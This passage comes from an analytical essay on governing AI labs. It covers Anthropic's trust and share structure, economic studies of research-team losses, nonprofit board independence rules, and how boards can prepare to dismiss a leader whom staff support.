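Amazon and Google therefore own stock without ordinary votes. This limits their influence as shareholders, but they can still press Anthropic as suppliers of its computing power, which is the concern the Harvard Law Review's chapter raises.

The trust chooses four of the seven directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) pointed out in early October that one of those four seats had been empty since May. That left the trust with three directors and the stockholders with three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. This was before the share sale, but it shows how a trust can lose its working majority simply by being slow to appoint a director.

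In late October the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so much depends on how well they choose directors and what those directors tell them.

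Because a single holder, the trust, elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, found that Anthropic was using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. California's terms require every member of OpenAI's nominating committee to be an independent director.

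### Who can overrule the trust

When Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026, they understood that a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen, but noted that the full details were not public. According to Longterm Wiki, an automated reference site, an earlier version of the company's charter set one threshold for modifying the trust at 85% of the voting power, though this may not be the current figure. By October the charter contained no clause that let stockholders override the trust, so loops inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also reported that the trust's terms were undisclosed.

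The share sale changed who could plausibly use this power. Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders generally cannot affect the result of stockholder votes. If the trust agreement counts votes in the same way, no supermajority is possible without the founders' share. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Fried and Reiter recommended a very different safeguard, which would let investors dismiss guardians who became too expensive. At Anthropic, the people who run the company hold most of the power.

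Even so, the threat of removal should make the arrangement more stable. Trustees who know they can be overruled have good reason to find out what founders and staff think before their directors do anything drastic. OpenAI's board failed to do this in 2023. Trustees may also prefer to press for many small changes rather than have one large confrontation.

The drawback is weaker protection when the mission requires a sacrifice. Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. Even an unused kill switch can have this effect, because trustees who expect to lose may never object. Outsiders would then struggle to tell whether the trustees were satisfied or had given up.

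If the founders remain more committed to safety than the market is, the trust loses little by needing their support. But if they change their minds or misjudge a risk, the trust may be unable to stop them. The trust will have more power over the founders' successors than over the founders who created it, because the founders' special share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

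The Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI cases give some support to the view that a company needs an orderly way to remove guardians who go badly wrong, but they don't show that investors should have that power. An attorney general or a court can remove a nonprofit's guardians, though slowly, and neither has a financial reason to prefer a faster release. Investors can act more quickly, but they are among the people whose pressure the guardians were supposed to resist.

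### What say Anthropic's researchers have

Researchers have a formal vote at Anthropic, but only as employees, because Class E goes to staff in general. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the plan as giving employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. According to Popular AI, the final version lets them vote on specified protections. It does not let them elect a director of their own.

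The vote could still be important. If the founders need the employees' support to overrule the trust, employees can protect the trust by withholding that support. OpenAI's staff had no comparable right when their company planned to end nonprofit control in 2024.

The same vote could work against the trust in a dispute like OpenAI's in November 2023. Suppose the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, but most of the founders and staff wanted him back. Employees could perhaps reverse the decision by voting with the founders, without threatening to leave. Anthropic would keep its researchers and avoid days of chaos, but the directors would lose at least as surely as OpenAI's did. Anthropic's structure may therefore do more to retain staff than to keep the board independent of a popular chief executive.

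Class E shares have no economic value, but employees who also own ordinary stock would have the same financial motives as OpenAI's staff had during their share sale. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's arrangement would have to work for 10 or 15 years before others might copy it. If a dispute reaches an employee vote, a secret ballot would show more about what researchers think than OpenAI's letter did, because employees wouldn't have to worry about others noticing that they hadn't signed.

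## What studies of lost scientists and nonprofit boards have measured

People who argue for continuity assume that a lab cannot quickly replace its researchers, and those who argue for independence assume that outside directors can judge a leader well. Economists have tested parts of both assumptions, though mostly by studying medical scientists, inventors and ordinary charities, not AI labs.

### How to measure the loss of a colleague

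To measure how losing a colleague affects researchers' output, economists study losses that had nothing to do with the work, such as sudden deaths. They match each person who lost a colleague with a similar person who did not, and compare how the output of each changed. Comparing labs that lose researchers with labs that don't would be misleading, because people often leave labs that are already in trouble, and that trouble may also cause any later fall in output.

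Suppose scientists who lost a colleague published 5 papers a year before the death and 4.4 after it, while similar scientists who had not lost one went from 5 to 4.8. Output fell by 0.6 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, so the death accounts for a loss of 0.4 papers a year, or about 8% of the 4.8 the bereaved scientists would otherwise have published. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the death, output would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Researchers can check whether the groups' output moved together in the years before the death, but they cannot observe what would have happened without it.

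### Collaborators, teams and departments

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) applied the method to American medical research in *Superstar Extinction*. Among 10,349 elite life scientists, they found 112 who had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at 67 or younger and while still doing research. These scientists had written papers with 5,267 other medical school faculty members. The economists matched 96% of those co-authors with similar scientists whose own eminent collaborators had lived.

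After the death, the co-authors' output fell by 8.2%, with each paper weighted by how often scientists cite its journal. The decline took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of reversing. It was smaller, but still statistically significant, for papers the co-authors wrote without the dead scientist.

Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas, because the decline was steeper among those who worked on topics similar to the dead scientist's. The loss of a skilled team member doesn't explain the details well. On average, co-authors had last published with the scientist nine years before the death, and only about an eighth worked at the same place. Close collaborators did not lose significantly more than casual ones. If the main loss was of ideas, a researcher who changes employers can remain useful to former colleagues, as long as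 the new employer allows them to publish and talk.

Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, tested more directly whether teams matter. They linked American patents to tax records and identified 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger between 1996 and 2012. They paired each with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents, then tracked the people who had worked with either inventor.

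| People around the dead inventor | Number | Change compared with the matched group |
|---|---|---|
| Co-inventors, who had shared a patent with them | 14,150 | After eight years, earnings were 4% lower and patents, weighted by citations, 15% lower |
| Coworkers at firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, who had never shared a patent with them | 13,828 | No loss; slightly more patents and a slightly higher chance of being in work |
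| Co-inventors of their co-inventors, with no direct tie to them | 11,264 | No significant change |

The loss was larger for pairs who had worked together intensively, and much smaller when Jaravel and colleagues counted only the patents survivors produced without the dead partner. It also appeared when the partners had worked for different employers, so disruption at the firm cannot explain it. The economists attribute the loss to team-specific capital, meaning skills and knowledge useful only with particular partners. Their results suggest that partners build this capital over several projects, rather than that some pairs simply suit each other from the start.

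This supports the claim that much of a lab's know-how belongs to its teams. But the coworkers' results are evidence against the broader fear that everyone in a lab suffers when a good researcher leaves. If teams acquire their know-how through experience, a lab can rebuild it, though the survivors in this study had not caught up after eight years.

The partner's seniority also mattered. Survivors lost more when the partner who died had been higher-paid, and those who lost a partner from a lower pay bracket showed no significant decline. The number of people who leave is therefore a poor measure of the damage, as it was at the Allen Institute.

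These two studies followed individuals. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) examined institutions, using the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists from German universities, which began in 1933, and the bombing of those universities during World War II. The study found that a 10% loss of human capital reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely output typically varies), and that the reduction persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered.

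However, in *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no effect of losing local colleagues, even very eminent ones, on the productivity of the scientists who stayed. Both findings can be true if departments lost the work of the dismissed scientists and could not find equally good replacements, while the remaining scientists were about as productive as before.

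Co-authors and students were exceptions. Jaravel and colleagues cite Waldinger's estimate that losing a co-author of average quality cut a scientist's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of local professors was very important for PhD students, who did not yet have a network elsewhere. A lab's junior researchers may depend similarly on its senior ones.

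Waldinger's work on departments comes closest to testing the argument for continuity, because it measures an institution's output for years after it lost scientists. Many of the dismissed scientists also continued their work abroad, much as researchers who leave a lab continue theirs at a rival. His comparison of people with equipment may not apply to AI, though. Training a large model requires far more equipment than most science did in the 1930s, and a lab short of computing power may lose its researchers because of it.

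### Newcomers after a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the narrow fields in which 452 eminent life scientists had been working before they died with similar fields whose leading scientists had lived. After the death, former collaborators published 20.7% less in the affected fields, while other researchers published 8.6% more. Within five years, this increase had fully offset the collaborators' decline, and the extra papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

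Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the field before. They took up its central questions but drew on more recent research, and mostly did not build on the dead scientist's papers. Few of the eminent scientists could have kept anyone out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that award federal medical research grants, and only three had edited journals. The economists think outsiders had instead been reluctant to challenge a famous figure.

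This is good evidence against treating continuity as valuable in itself. A lab that keeps the same leaders for many years may also be discouraging people with better ideas, and its directors would struggle to notice because those people never apply.

The benefits are easy to exaggerate, however. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their extra work in these fields replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The gains were largest where the dead scientist's research was already losing momentum. Newcomers can also start publishing in a scientific field without being invited, but a lab has to hire them and pay for their computing. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences organised differently from medicine, such as particle physics, where expensive equipment concentrates the work in a few large teams. Training frontier models looks more like particle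 physics in this respect.

Fewer outsiders entered the field when the surviving collaborators were a close-knit group or controlled more of the field's funding, though these differences were not always statistically significant. If labs work the same way, a board that replaces a leader and keeps the leader's whole inner circle may preserve the know-how but get little change of direction.

### Researchers who leave for companies

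Several recent studies have tracked AI researchers who left universities for industry. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked academic papers to US Census employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. They found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics.

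In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) used data on 150,000 computer scientists and found a major shift towards the top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Publishing at AI conferences predicted a move to one of those firms more strongly than a move to a university. A nonprofit lab that publishes all its work may therefore be advertising its staff to employers who can pay them much more.

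Schneier's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 study which estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. That ratio compares two very different groups, and the number of professors who leave can still be small. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* reports a count by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who found that 211 AI faculty left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, about 14 a year. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups.

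*Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a summary of the study by Akcigit and colleagues, compares researchers who moved permanently to industry with similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. Those who moved to industry published 65% fewer papers a year and earned 63% more. They also produced 530% more patents, but from a very low base, since their chance of patenting anything rose by only six percentage points. The literature survey *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 143,000 AI researchers by Jurowetzki and colleagues, which found that the longer people spent in industry, the less novel and less cited their work became.

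These figures partly support the assumption that departing researchers go to employers less committed to the mission. If the mission is open research, as it partly is at the Allen Institute, the public loses most of the papers those researchers would have written. The figures are much less useful when the mission is safety, because a count of papers doesn't measure how careful an employer is.

The move may not have caused the whole change, since people tired of publishing may be the ones who take industry jobs. These studies mostly compare companies with universities. Nobody seems to have published similar figures for nonprofit labs, so the Allen Institute's departures in 2026 are still an isolated case.

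### When a team leaves together

The effect of a mass resignation is hard to predict from studies of scientists' deaths. Unlike a scientist who has died, one who resigns may still answer former colleagues' questions, or may be helping a competitor. Deaths also usually remove one person at a time, and they give the remaining staff no reason to think worse of their employer, while a resignation in protest may persuade others to follow.

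In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose employers had gone bankrupt. They found that inventors who depended on teams went on to produce fewer and less influential patents. But former collaborators often moved to the same new firm, and inventors who relocated together became more productive.

A team can therefore take its know-how with it. That is good for the researchers and perhaps for science, but it hurts the lab more than losing the same number of people separately, because a rival gains a working team. The bankruptcy results probably overstate how well teams work after a move, since the inventors who chose to stay together were likely those whose teams worked best.

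Timing is another difficulty. The medical scientists' decline took several years to show up in their publications, whereas an AI lab can fall a generation of models behind in one year. A lab might lose its funding or reputation before the kind of decline these economists measured became visible.

### Whether independent boards do better

The research on boards is weaker because charities choose their own directors. Careful managers may attract careful directors, so a good record could be due to the managers rather than the board.

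Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2015), in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations*, examined theft and misuse of charities' assets. They took 764 cases that American charities had reported on their tax returns for 2008 to 2012, and matched each with a charity of similar size and type that reported none. When they tested eleven features of governance together, charities that had outside audits, a conflict-of-interest policy and a board that read the tax return before filing were less likely to report a loss. The proportion of independent directors made no significant difference in that test. Independent directors made up an average of 81% of the board at the charities that reported losses and 84% at the others.

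Harris and colleagues say that they found associations but did not prove causation. Their result is only weak evidence that independence is useless, because at least half the charities in each group had fully independent boards, which left little variation to study. A vigilant board may also discover and report more thefts, which would make it look worse in the data. The tax form defines independence mainly by pay and financial dealings with the charity, so it leaves out friendships with the chief executive and ties to rival employers.

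In the same study, charities with government grants were 38% less likely to report a loss, with complexity and other factors held equal. Harris and colleagues measured complexity by counting a charity's types of income, including government grants. In their model, adding a government grant to existing income raises a charity's predicted risk, because the added complexity outweighs the benefit of the grant. The 38% figure therefore may not show that funders' oversight protects charities. Their similar estimate for charities with public bond debt does not have this problem.

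A New York law created something closer to an experiment by barring nonprofit executives, from July 2014, from taking part in their boards' discussions and votes on their own pay. In *Regulating CEO Pay*, Babenko, Bennett and Sen (2021) studied 14,765 nonprofits in New York and other states from 2009 to 2017. Chief executives' pay in New York fell by 2% to 3% relative to other states. These executives worked slightly longer hours and were not unusually likely to leave. Donations, the number of volunteers and revenue per employee rose, while administrative efficiency did not change.

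The result on pay is fairly convincing, because other executives at the same nonprofits had no such fall in pay. Babenko and colleagues could not make the same comparison for donations, which go to the whole organisation, so a strong New York economy might explain some of that increase. The law also required written conflict-of-interest and whistleblower policies, but they found similar results at nonprofits that already complied with its other governance rules.

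Their study shows that directors decide differently when the chief executive is absent from a discussion, which is only one form of independence from management. It does not show that outsiders make better directors than insiders. The closest evidence on that question comes from ordinary companies. Babenko and colleagues cite a study in which chief executives' pay fell after new rules required more independent boards, but other researchers found that the effect shrank substantially when they left out two unusual cases.

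Even independent directors need a way to judge a leader's performance. In *Control Without Ownership*, a study of nonprofit hospitals, Lewellen and her co-authors found that chief executives' pay and turnover responded to the hospital's profits. They note that nonprofits' goals are harder to define and measure than those of companies. In *Does the Structure and Composition of the Board Matter?*, Oster and O'Regan found signs that executives of New York City nonprofits used their power to push boards towards fundraising and away from monitoring. An AI lab's directors could likewise be formally independent but spend most of their time on money, which is much easier to measure than progress towards safe or useful AI.

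The hospital research also suggests a drawback of outside supervision. *Control Without Ownership*, a Cato Institute brief on the same project, reports that stricter state oversight reduced takeovers of nonprofit hospitals regardless of how well they performed, and caused some poor performers to close instead of being sold. An attorney general who guards a nonprofit lab's independence could make it harder for a failing lab to pass its work to someone who could continue it.

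None of these studies measures independence from investors or from staff, the two kinds that mattered most at OpenAI after the directors acted.

### Dismissing a leader whom the staff support

There seem to be no quantitative studies of what happens when a board removes a leader whom most of the staff want to keep, or of whether a board that gives in when staff threaten to leave faces more such threats later, as the argument for independence predicts. Few research organisations have been through such a dispute, and the best-known cases are probably the ones that went badly. A board that dismissed a popular leader and kept its researchers would attract much less attention, so a list of cases drawn from the news would exaggerate the risk of losing staff.

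A better study could start with tax returns, on which American nonprofits name their officers each year. Economists could identify every research nonprofit that changed its chief executive, find out which boards dismissed theirs, and use publication records to count the researchers who left over the next three years. Comparing the nonprofits that dismissed their chief executives with those whose chief executives died in office would help separate the effect of losing a leader from the effect of the board's decision to remove one.

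The hardest part would be finding out whether the staff had supported the leader. Anonymous surveys from before the dismissal would be the best source, because what people say afterwards may depend on who won.

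## Rules a lab can adopt before a dispute

Without studies of boards that dismissed popular leaders, a lab writing rules for that situation has to rely on a few cases and the experience of board members. Holden Karnofsky was a grant-maker and sat on five nonprofit boards when he wrote *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*. He thinks directors have great power over organisations they often barely know, with unclear responsibilities and almost no accountability, because only other directors can dismiss them. His most important test of directors is whether they will get the chief executive replaced when, and only when, that would be good for the mission.

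Karnofsky gives no real examples, so readers can't check his account against particular charities. He also argues that a year-old nonprofit with three employees should not spend much effort on its board if the worst likely result of a weak one is wasting a modest budget. Larger labs have more at stake, but every rule still requires them to spend time or money or give up some secrecy.

### Two tests of independence

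*California Corporations Code section 5227* allows at most 49% of a charity's directors to be "interested persons". These are people the charity has paid for services in the previous 12 months, apart from reasonable pay for serving as a director, and their close relatives by blood or marriage. On a seven-member board, at most three directors may be interested persons.

On any board of up to 50 people, California's limit means that fewer than half the directors may be interested. A six-member board may have two interested directors but not three. OpenAI had three executives among its six directors in November 2023. The limit probably did not apply to OpenAI, because its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. The limit also covers only pay from the charity, so a salary from a subsidiary might not count.

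If a charity breaks the limit, a court can order it to elect more directors, enlarge the board or remove someone, but breaking the limit does not invalidate the charity's contracts. Directors are among those who can sue. In *Turner v. Victoria*, Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) applied the same standing rule to breaches of charitable trust.

The federal test works differently. Most sizeable American charities file an annual return, Form 990, on which they state how many voting directors they have and how many are independent. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), a director is independent if, throughout the year,

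1. neither the charity nor a related organisation paid the director as an officer or employee;
2. they paid the director no more than $10,000 as a contractor, apart from reasonable pay for board service;
3. neither the director nor a family member had dealings with the charity large enough to appear on the return's list of transactions with insiders; and
4. neither had dealings of that size with a related organisation.

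A director can count as independent no matter how much he or she donates. Charities may not substitute their own definition, according to the IRS's *Form 990 Part VI*, but they may rely on directors' answers to a questionnaire to decide who qualifies. The definition is used only for reporting, so a charity doesn't violate it by having no independent directors.

The table applies both tests to an invented seven-member board.

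| Director | Interested under California's rule | Independent on the tax form |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried chief executive | Yes | No |
| Salaried researcher whom the staff elected | Yes | No |
| Professor who earned $8,000 as a consultant to the lab | Yes | Yes |
| Donor of $5 million | No | Yes |
| Founder who left the payroll three years ago | No | Yes |
| Old friend of the chief executive | No | Yes |
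| Executive at a company that recruits AI researchers | No | Yes |

Three of the seven directors (43%) are interested, so the board complies with California's limit. Five (71%) are independent on the tax form. If the lab paid the old friend $5,000 for advice, four directors (57%) would be interested and the board would exceed the limit, but its tax form would still list five directors as independent.

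The donor, the friend and the company executive pass both tests, although each has a tie that could matter in a dispute over the lab's leader. A lab can write a stricter definition of independence that rules out major funders, close friends of the leader and anyone whose employer competes for its researchers. This leaves fewer candidates and may exclude many of the people who understand the work best.

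### Who sits on the boards now

| Lab | Voting directors | Independent | Test and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 5 | 3 | US tax form, end of 2024 |
| Allen Institute for AI | 7 | 7 | Neither employed nor paid by the institute, 2024 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 11 | 10 | Not an employee, September 2026 |
| Alan Turing Institute | 9 | 4 | Not from a founding university, December 2025 |

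The figures in the third column can't be compared with each other, because the labs' circumstances required different tests. All nine of the Turing's trustees would count as independent if the test were whether they worked for it. The Allen Institute, which files as a private foundation, does not report a count on the federal test.

MIRI is a small charity that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. According to its *Form 990* (2025), it had 28 employees in 2024, and its chair was also its head researcher. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Edwin Evans, an unpaid director that year, among donors of at least $500,000. The tax form reports three independent directors, and Evans could still count as one. That need not be a problem, but the count does not show whether an independent director is also a major donor.

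A former executive of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could come to count as independent just because time had passed. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that METR paid Emma Abele about $190,000 in 2024, when she held senior executive posts. She has been on leave from the staff since February 2025 and sits on the board, according to METR's *Emma Abele*. After a full tax year without pay, she could pass the federal test for independence. Her knowledge of METR would make her a better-informed director than most outsiders, but she might find it harder to judge former colleagues.

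Adam Gleave was an unpaid METR director in 2024. *Adam Gleave*, a page published when METR was called ARC Evals, describes him as the founder and chief executive of FAR, now FAR.AI, another AI safety nonprofit. He can assess METR's research, but he also runs an organisation that might want to hire METR's researchers. FAR.AI's home page, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, names one board member, Bri Treece, along with its leaders and staff.

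A lab could address overlaps of this kind by advertising for directors. An academic commenting on *Open board recruitment should be a norm*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argued that people without ties to the movement's organisations would bring fewer apparent conflicts of interest. The commenter also thought these organisations could learn from people who had governed traditional nonprofits. But an outsider may take a year or more to understand an AI lab, and its researchers may be slower to trust a stranger's judgment about their leader.

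### Seats for staff, founders and funders

A researcher on the board can tell the other directors what colleagues think and which departures would do the most damage. Karnofsky nevertheless recommends limiting the number of employees on a board, because they report to the chief executive. In California, a staff director would also take one of the three seats that paid people can hold on a seven-member board.

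A lab can get some of the benefit by letting researchers nominate an outside director, such as a retired scientist or a former colleague, whose salary the chief executive would not control. This director would know less about the lab's daily life, though, and would need regular meetings with staff to be much use.

It is harder to decide whether founders should sit on the board. They often understand the mission better than anyone, and researchers may have joined because of them. But a founder who runs the lab and picks its directors chooses their own supervisors. Karnofsky distinguishes between directors whom a founder trusts to fire them if that were right and directors who will always back the founder. A lab could let its founder keep a seat for a fixed number of years after stepping down as chief executive, but not chair the board. If an employee does chair it, as at MIRI in 2024, Karnofsky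 suggests appointing a lead independent director who can set agendas and run meetings when the chair has a conflict of interest.

His advice on funders is mixed. He thinks filling a board with people chosen to raise money is bad for governance, but he also names major funders as possible good directors, because they may care enough to challenge a failing chief executive. A reader replying to *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* on LessWrong, a discussion site, objected that boards are not the only check on chief executives, because large funders have enormous power over small organisations and often investigate them thoroughly.

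If that is right, a large funder may not need a board seat. It could receive the same financial reports as the directors and meet them once a year, without voting on who leads the lab, though some donors will give less without a vote. If a funder has a seat, the lab can require that director to leave the room when the board discusses the funder's grants.

Financial reserves also make directors more independent of funders. At the end of 2024, MIRI had net assets of $15.2 million and had spent $6.5 million that year, so it could have operated for more than two years without new income. METR's net assets of $5.4 million would have covered about eight months of its 2024 spending. METR also reduces its dependence by taking no money from frontier AI companies and refusing donations from their employees, but it uses free access to the companies' models, which they could withdraw. Money held in reserve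 for a dispute that may never come can't be spent on research.

### Appointing and removing directors

A majority of directors can usually remove a colleague, so a chief executive with enough allies on the board can get rid of a critic before the critic finds the votes to act. To make this harder, a lab could require a two-thirds vote and a stated reason to remove a director. On a seven-member board, that means five votes instead of four. The rule would also protect a lazy or disruptive director, so it works better with fixed terms, after which directors leave without a removal vote.

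A lab needs a deadline for filling board vacancies, since empty seats helped determine whether OpenAI's board could act in 2023. If the board hasn't filled a seat within, say, 90 days, an outside body could choose someone. The deadline might lead to a hurried appointment, but neither side in a dispute could gain by leaving the seat empty.

The State Bar of California explained in 2009 that a California charity's bylaws may let a third party name directors, or require a third party's consent to changes in the bylaws. Under California's *AB 1233* (2009), a right to name directors ends when its holder dies or ceases to exist, so an established university would be a more durable choice than a founder. The third party should not be an investor or an employer that could hire the lab's researchers, which rules out many universities with large AI departments.

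A lab can also decide in advance that directors it employs don't vote on the chief executive's job, if the law where it is incorporated allows this. OpenAI's three outside directors would then not have needed Sutskever's vote. But two of those three would have been a majority, and leaving the decision to so few people is risky. Requiring at least four eligible voters would reduce that risk.

### An inquiry before dismissal

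The OpenAI board's poor preparation in 2023 suggests that directors should investigate before they dismiss anyone, but an inquiry can alert the leader to a possible dismissal. A lab can avoid this by making most of the inquiry routine.

Karnofsky recommends regular reviews in which a director interviews the chief executive's direct reports and perhaps other staff. If the reviews happen every year, a director's questions don't signal that anything is wrong. He admits that staff are often reluctant to be frank with a director, even when promised anonymity. He would also schedule a closed session at every board meeting, so that directors can talk without the chief executive. If the chair instead asks whether anyone wants a closed session, saying yes implies a complaint. Some boards make time by approving routine items in a single vote, as a reader noted on LessWrong.

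If a serious concern about the leader emerges, the outside directors need authority to hire a lawyer and preserve documents without asking management. They should speak to people who witnessed the events, and let the leader respond to the evidence before a final vote. Putting the leader on short paid leave, with the deputy in charge, might give them time to do this. The lab would face several weeks of uncertainty, during which a popular leader could campaign to stay. In an emergency, for example if there is evidence that the leader is destroying records, the directors may have to act first and complete the inquiry afterwards.

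A board can also remain uncertain about its chief executive for too long. Karnofsky quotes LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on treating a board's confidence as a traffic light. Green means the chief executive decides and the board advises, yellow means directors have doubts, and red means the board knows it needs someone else. Hoffman insists that directors agree how long yellow will last and what would end it, because a chief executive under permanent suspicion cannot run the organisation. A 60-day limit would allow time to interview perhaps 20 people, but probably not to review tens of thousands of documents.

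### A successor and a plan for telling the staff

In an article that Rutgers republished, Paul Washington of The Conference Board, a business research group, called succession planning the most important lesson of the OpenAI dispute. Any lab needs a plan in case its chief executive dies or falls ill. The directors can therefore prepare one openly, choose a deputy and let researchers get used to working for that person, without revealing any doubts about the current leader.

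The successor should be someone who would accept the board's decision and whom the researchers would willingly work for. These qualities may conflict, because the deputy the staff like best is often the leader's closest ally. An outsider is more likely to support the board but less likely to keep the researchers. A lab could prepare one candidate of each kind and ask about trust in senior managers in its regular staff surveys. The leader may see a named deputy as a rival, and the deputy may start to want the job.

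The LessWrong reader doubted that every organisation can survive a change of leader. The reader argued that a group built around one person's project may have to choose between keeping its founder and becoming a "zombie org that probably dies shortly". In that case the board might do better to close the group and redistribute its money in an orderly way. A small lab could prepare by agreeing with another charity on who would take its researchers and unfinished work. The agreement would be hard to keep up to date, but it would give directors an alternative to letting a hostile employer hire the team.

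Washington also thought that OpenAI's staff might not have written their letter if they had better understood who held power and how. Peregrine, Louthian and Elson similarly inferred in their CLS Blue Sky Blog article that several groups at the company had not fully appreciated the nonprofit board's authority. Explaining that authority to every new researcher would take very little effort. But it probably would not have prevented the letter by itself, because the signatories' main complaint was that the directors had given no evidence.

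The directors should therefore write their explanation before they vote. On the day of the decision, staff need to hear

- who is in charge and for how long;
- that their pay, projects and computing budgets continue;
- why the board acted, with at least one example that someone other than the directors can confirm; and
- when they can question the directors, preferably the same day.

Team leaders could hear an hour or two earlier so they are ready for questions. A week's notice would let them prepare properly but would make a leak very likely. Too much detail in the example may identify a witness or expose the lab to a defamation claim. If the best evidence has to stay confidential, the directors can ask someone the staff respect to read it and say whether it supports the directors' account.

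### Pay that does not depend on the leader

A lab whose employees hold shares could arrange for them to sell on fixed dates, with several possible buyers and terms that don't mention who the chief executive is. This could weaken the kind of financial motive that OpenAI's staff had in 2023, though buyers could still withdraw or offer less after a chief executive is dismissed.

A charity that pays only salaries could promise a retention payment to anyone who stays for six months after a change of leader. At METR, which spent about $4.1 million on salaries and executive compensation in 2024, three months' pay for everyone would have cost roughly $1 million, or an eighth of that year's total spending. The charity would owe the money only if the leader left, but much of it would go to people who would have stayed anyway.

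The promise must apply to any departure of the chief executive, including a voluntary one, or it will look like a bribe to accept a dismissal. It would do little to keep a researcher whom a rival offered several times their salary, but it might give people time to see whether their colleagues were really leaving before they decided.

### A route from researchers to directors

Under the whistleblower policy in FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*, employees who know of illegal, dishonest or fraudulent activity should contact their supervisor or the chief executive, or any director if that would not be appropriate. Staff can therefore go to a director when the chief executive is involved. The policy doesn't obviously cover a researcher who thinks the lab is legally and honestly abandoning its mission, or taking a risk that the directors don't know about. A lab could extend the policy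 to cover both concerns.

Karnofsky suggests naming one director as a staff liaison, who talks to employees often, offers confidentiality and builds trust over time. Researchers are more likely to approach a director they have met. The work could take several hours a week, but three people listed on MIRI's 2024 tax return, presumably its outside directors, each worked only about one hour a week for the charity. A lab may therefore have to pay its liaison. California and the IRS both let directors receive reasonable pay for board service and still count as independent.

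Researchers who use the complaint route also need protection. A committee of outside directors could review the dismissal of any researcher who had used it in the past year, before the dismissal took effect. Some employees might then complain because they expected to lose their jobs. The committee could limit this problem by deciding within a week or two and asking only whether the complaint had led to the dismissal.

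### When removing the leader is worth the departures

The following example is invented, and so are all its numbers. Suppose keeping the leader is worth 60 points to the mission. Removing the leader would be worth 100 if everybody stayed, and proportionately less as people leave:

value of removal = 100 × share of staff who stay

Removal is better than yielding only if more than 60% of the staff stay. If 90% threaten to leave and half of those mean it, 45% will leave and 55% will stay, so the board should yield. With a successor whom the researchers trust, 70% might stay, in which case removal is better.

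| Situation | Share who stay | Value of removal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% threaten to leave, half mean it | 55% | 55 | Keep the leader |
| 90% threaten to leave, 40% of them mean it | 64% | 64 | Remove |
| A trusted successor takes over | 70% | 70 | Remove |
| As in the first row, but each person who leaves is still worth a fifth as much to the mission elsewhere | 55% | 64 | Remove |

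If 90% of staff threaten to leave, the break-even point comes when about 44% of them would actually go, because 0.44 × 90% is about 40%. No board could reliably distinguish 44% from 50% during a crisis. How much the directors value keeping the leader matters just as much. If they valued it at 50 points instead of 60, they should go ahead with the removal even when only 55% of staff would stay.

The figure for keeping the leader should also include people who would leave if the leader stayed, as many of OpenAI's safety researchers later did. A simple count of departures also ignores which teams people leave. The last row of the table would change if the researchers went to a careless rival, because their work there could harm the mission.

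The example is most useful for deciding what to prepare. In it, a trusted successor raises the value of the board's best choice from 60 to 70. If directors put the chance of such a dispute at one in ten, preparing the successor is worth about one point on average, which would justify a few days of their time each year but not a major reorganisation.

### How a calculating board invites threats

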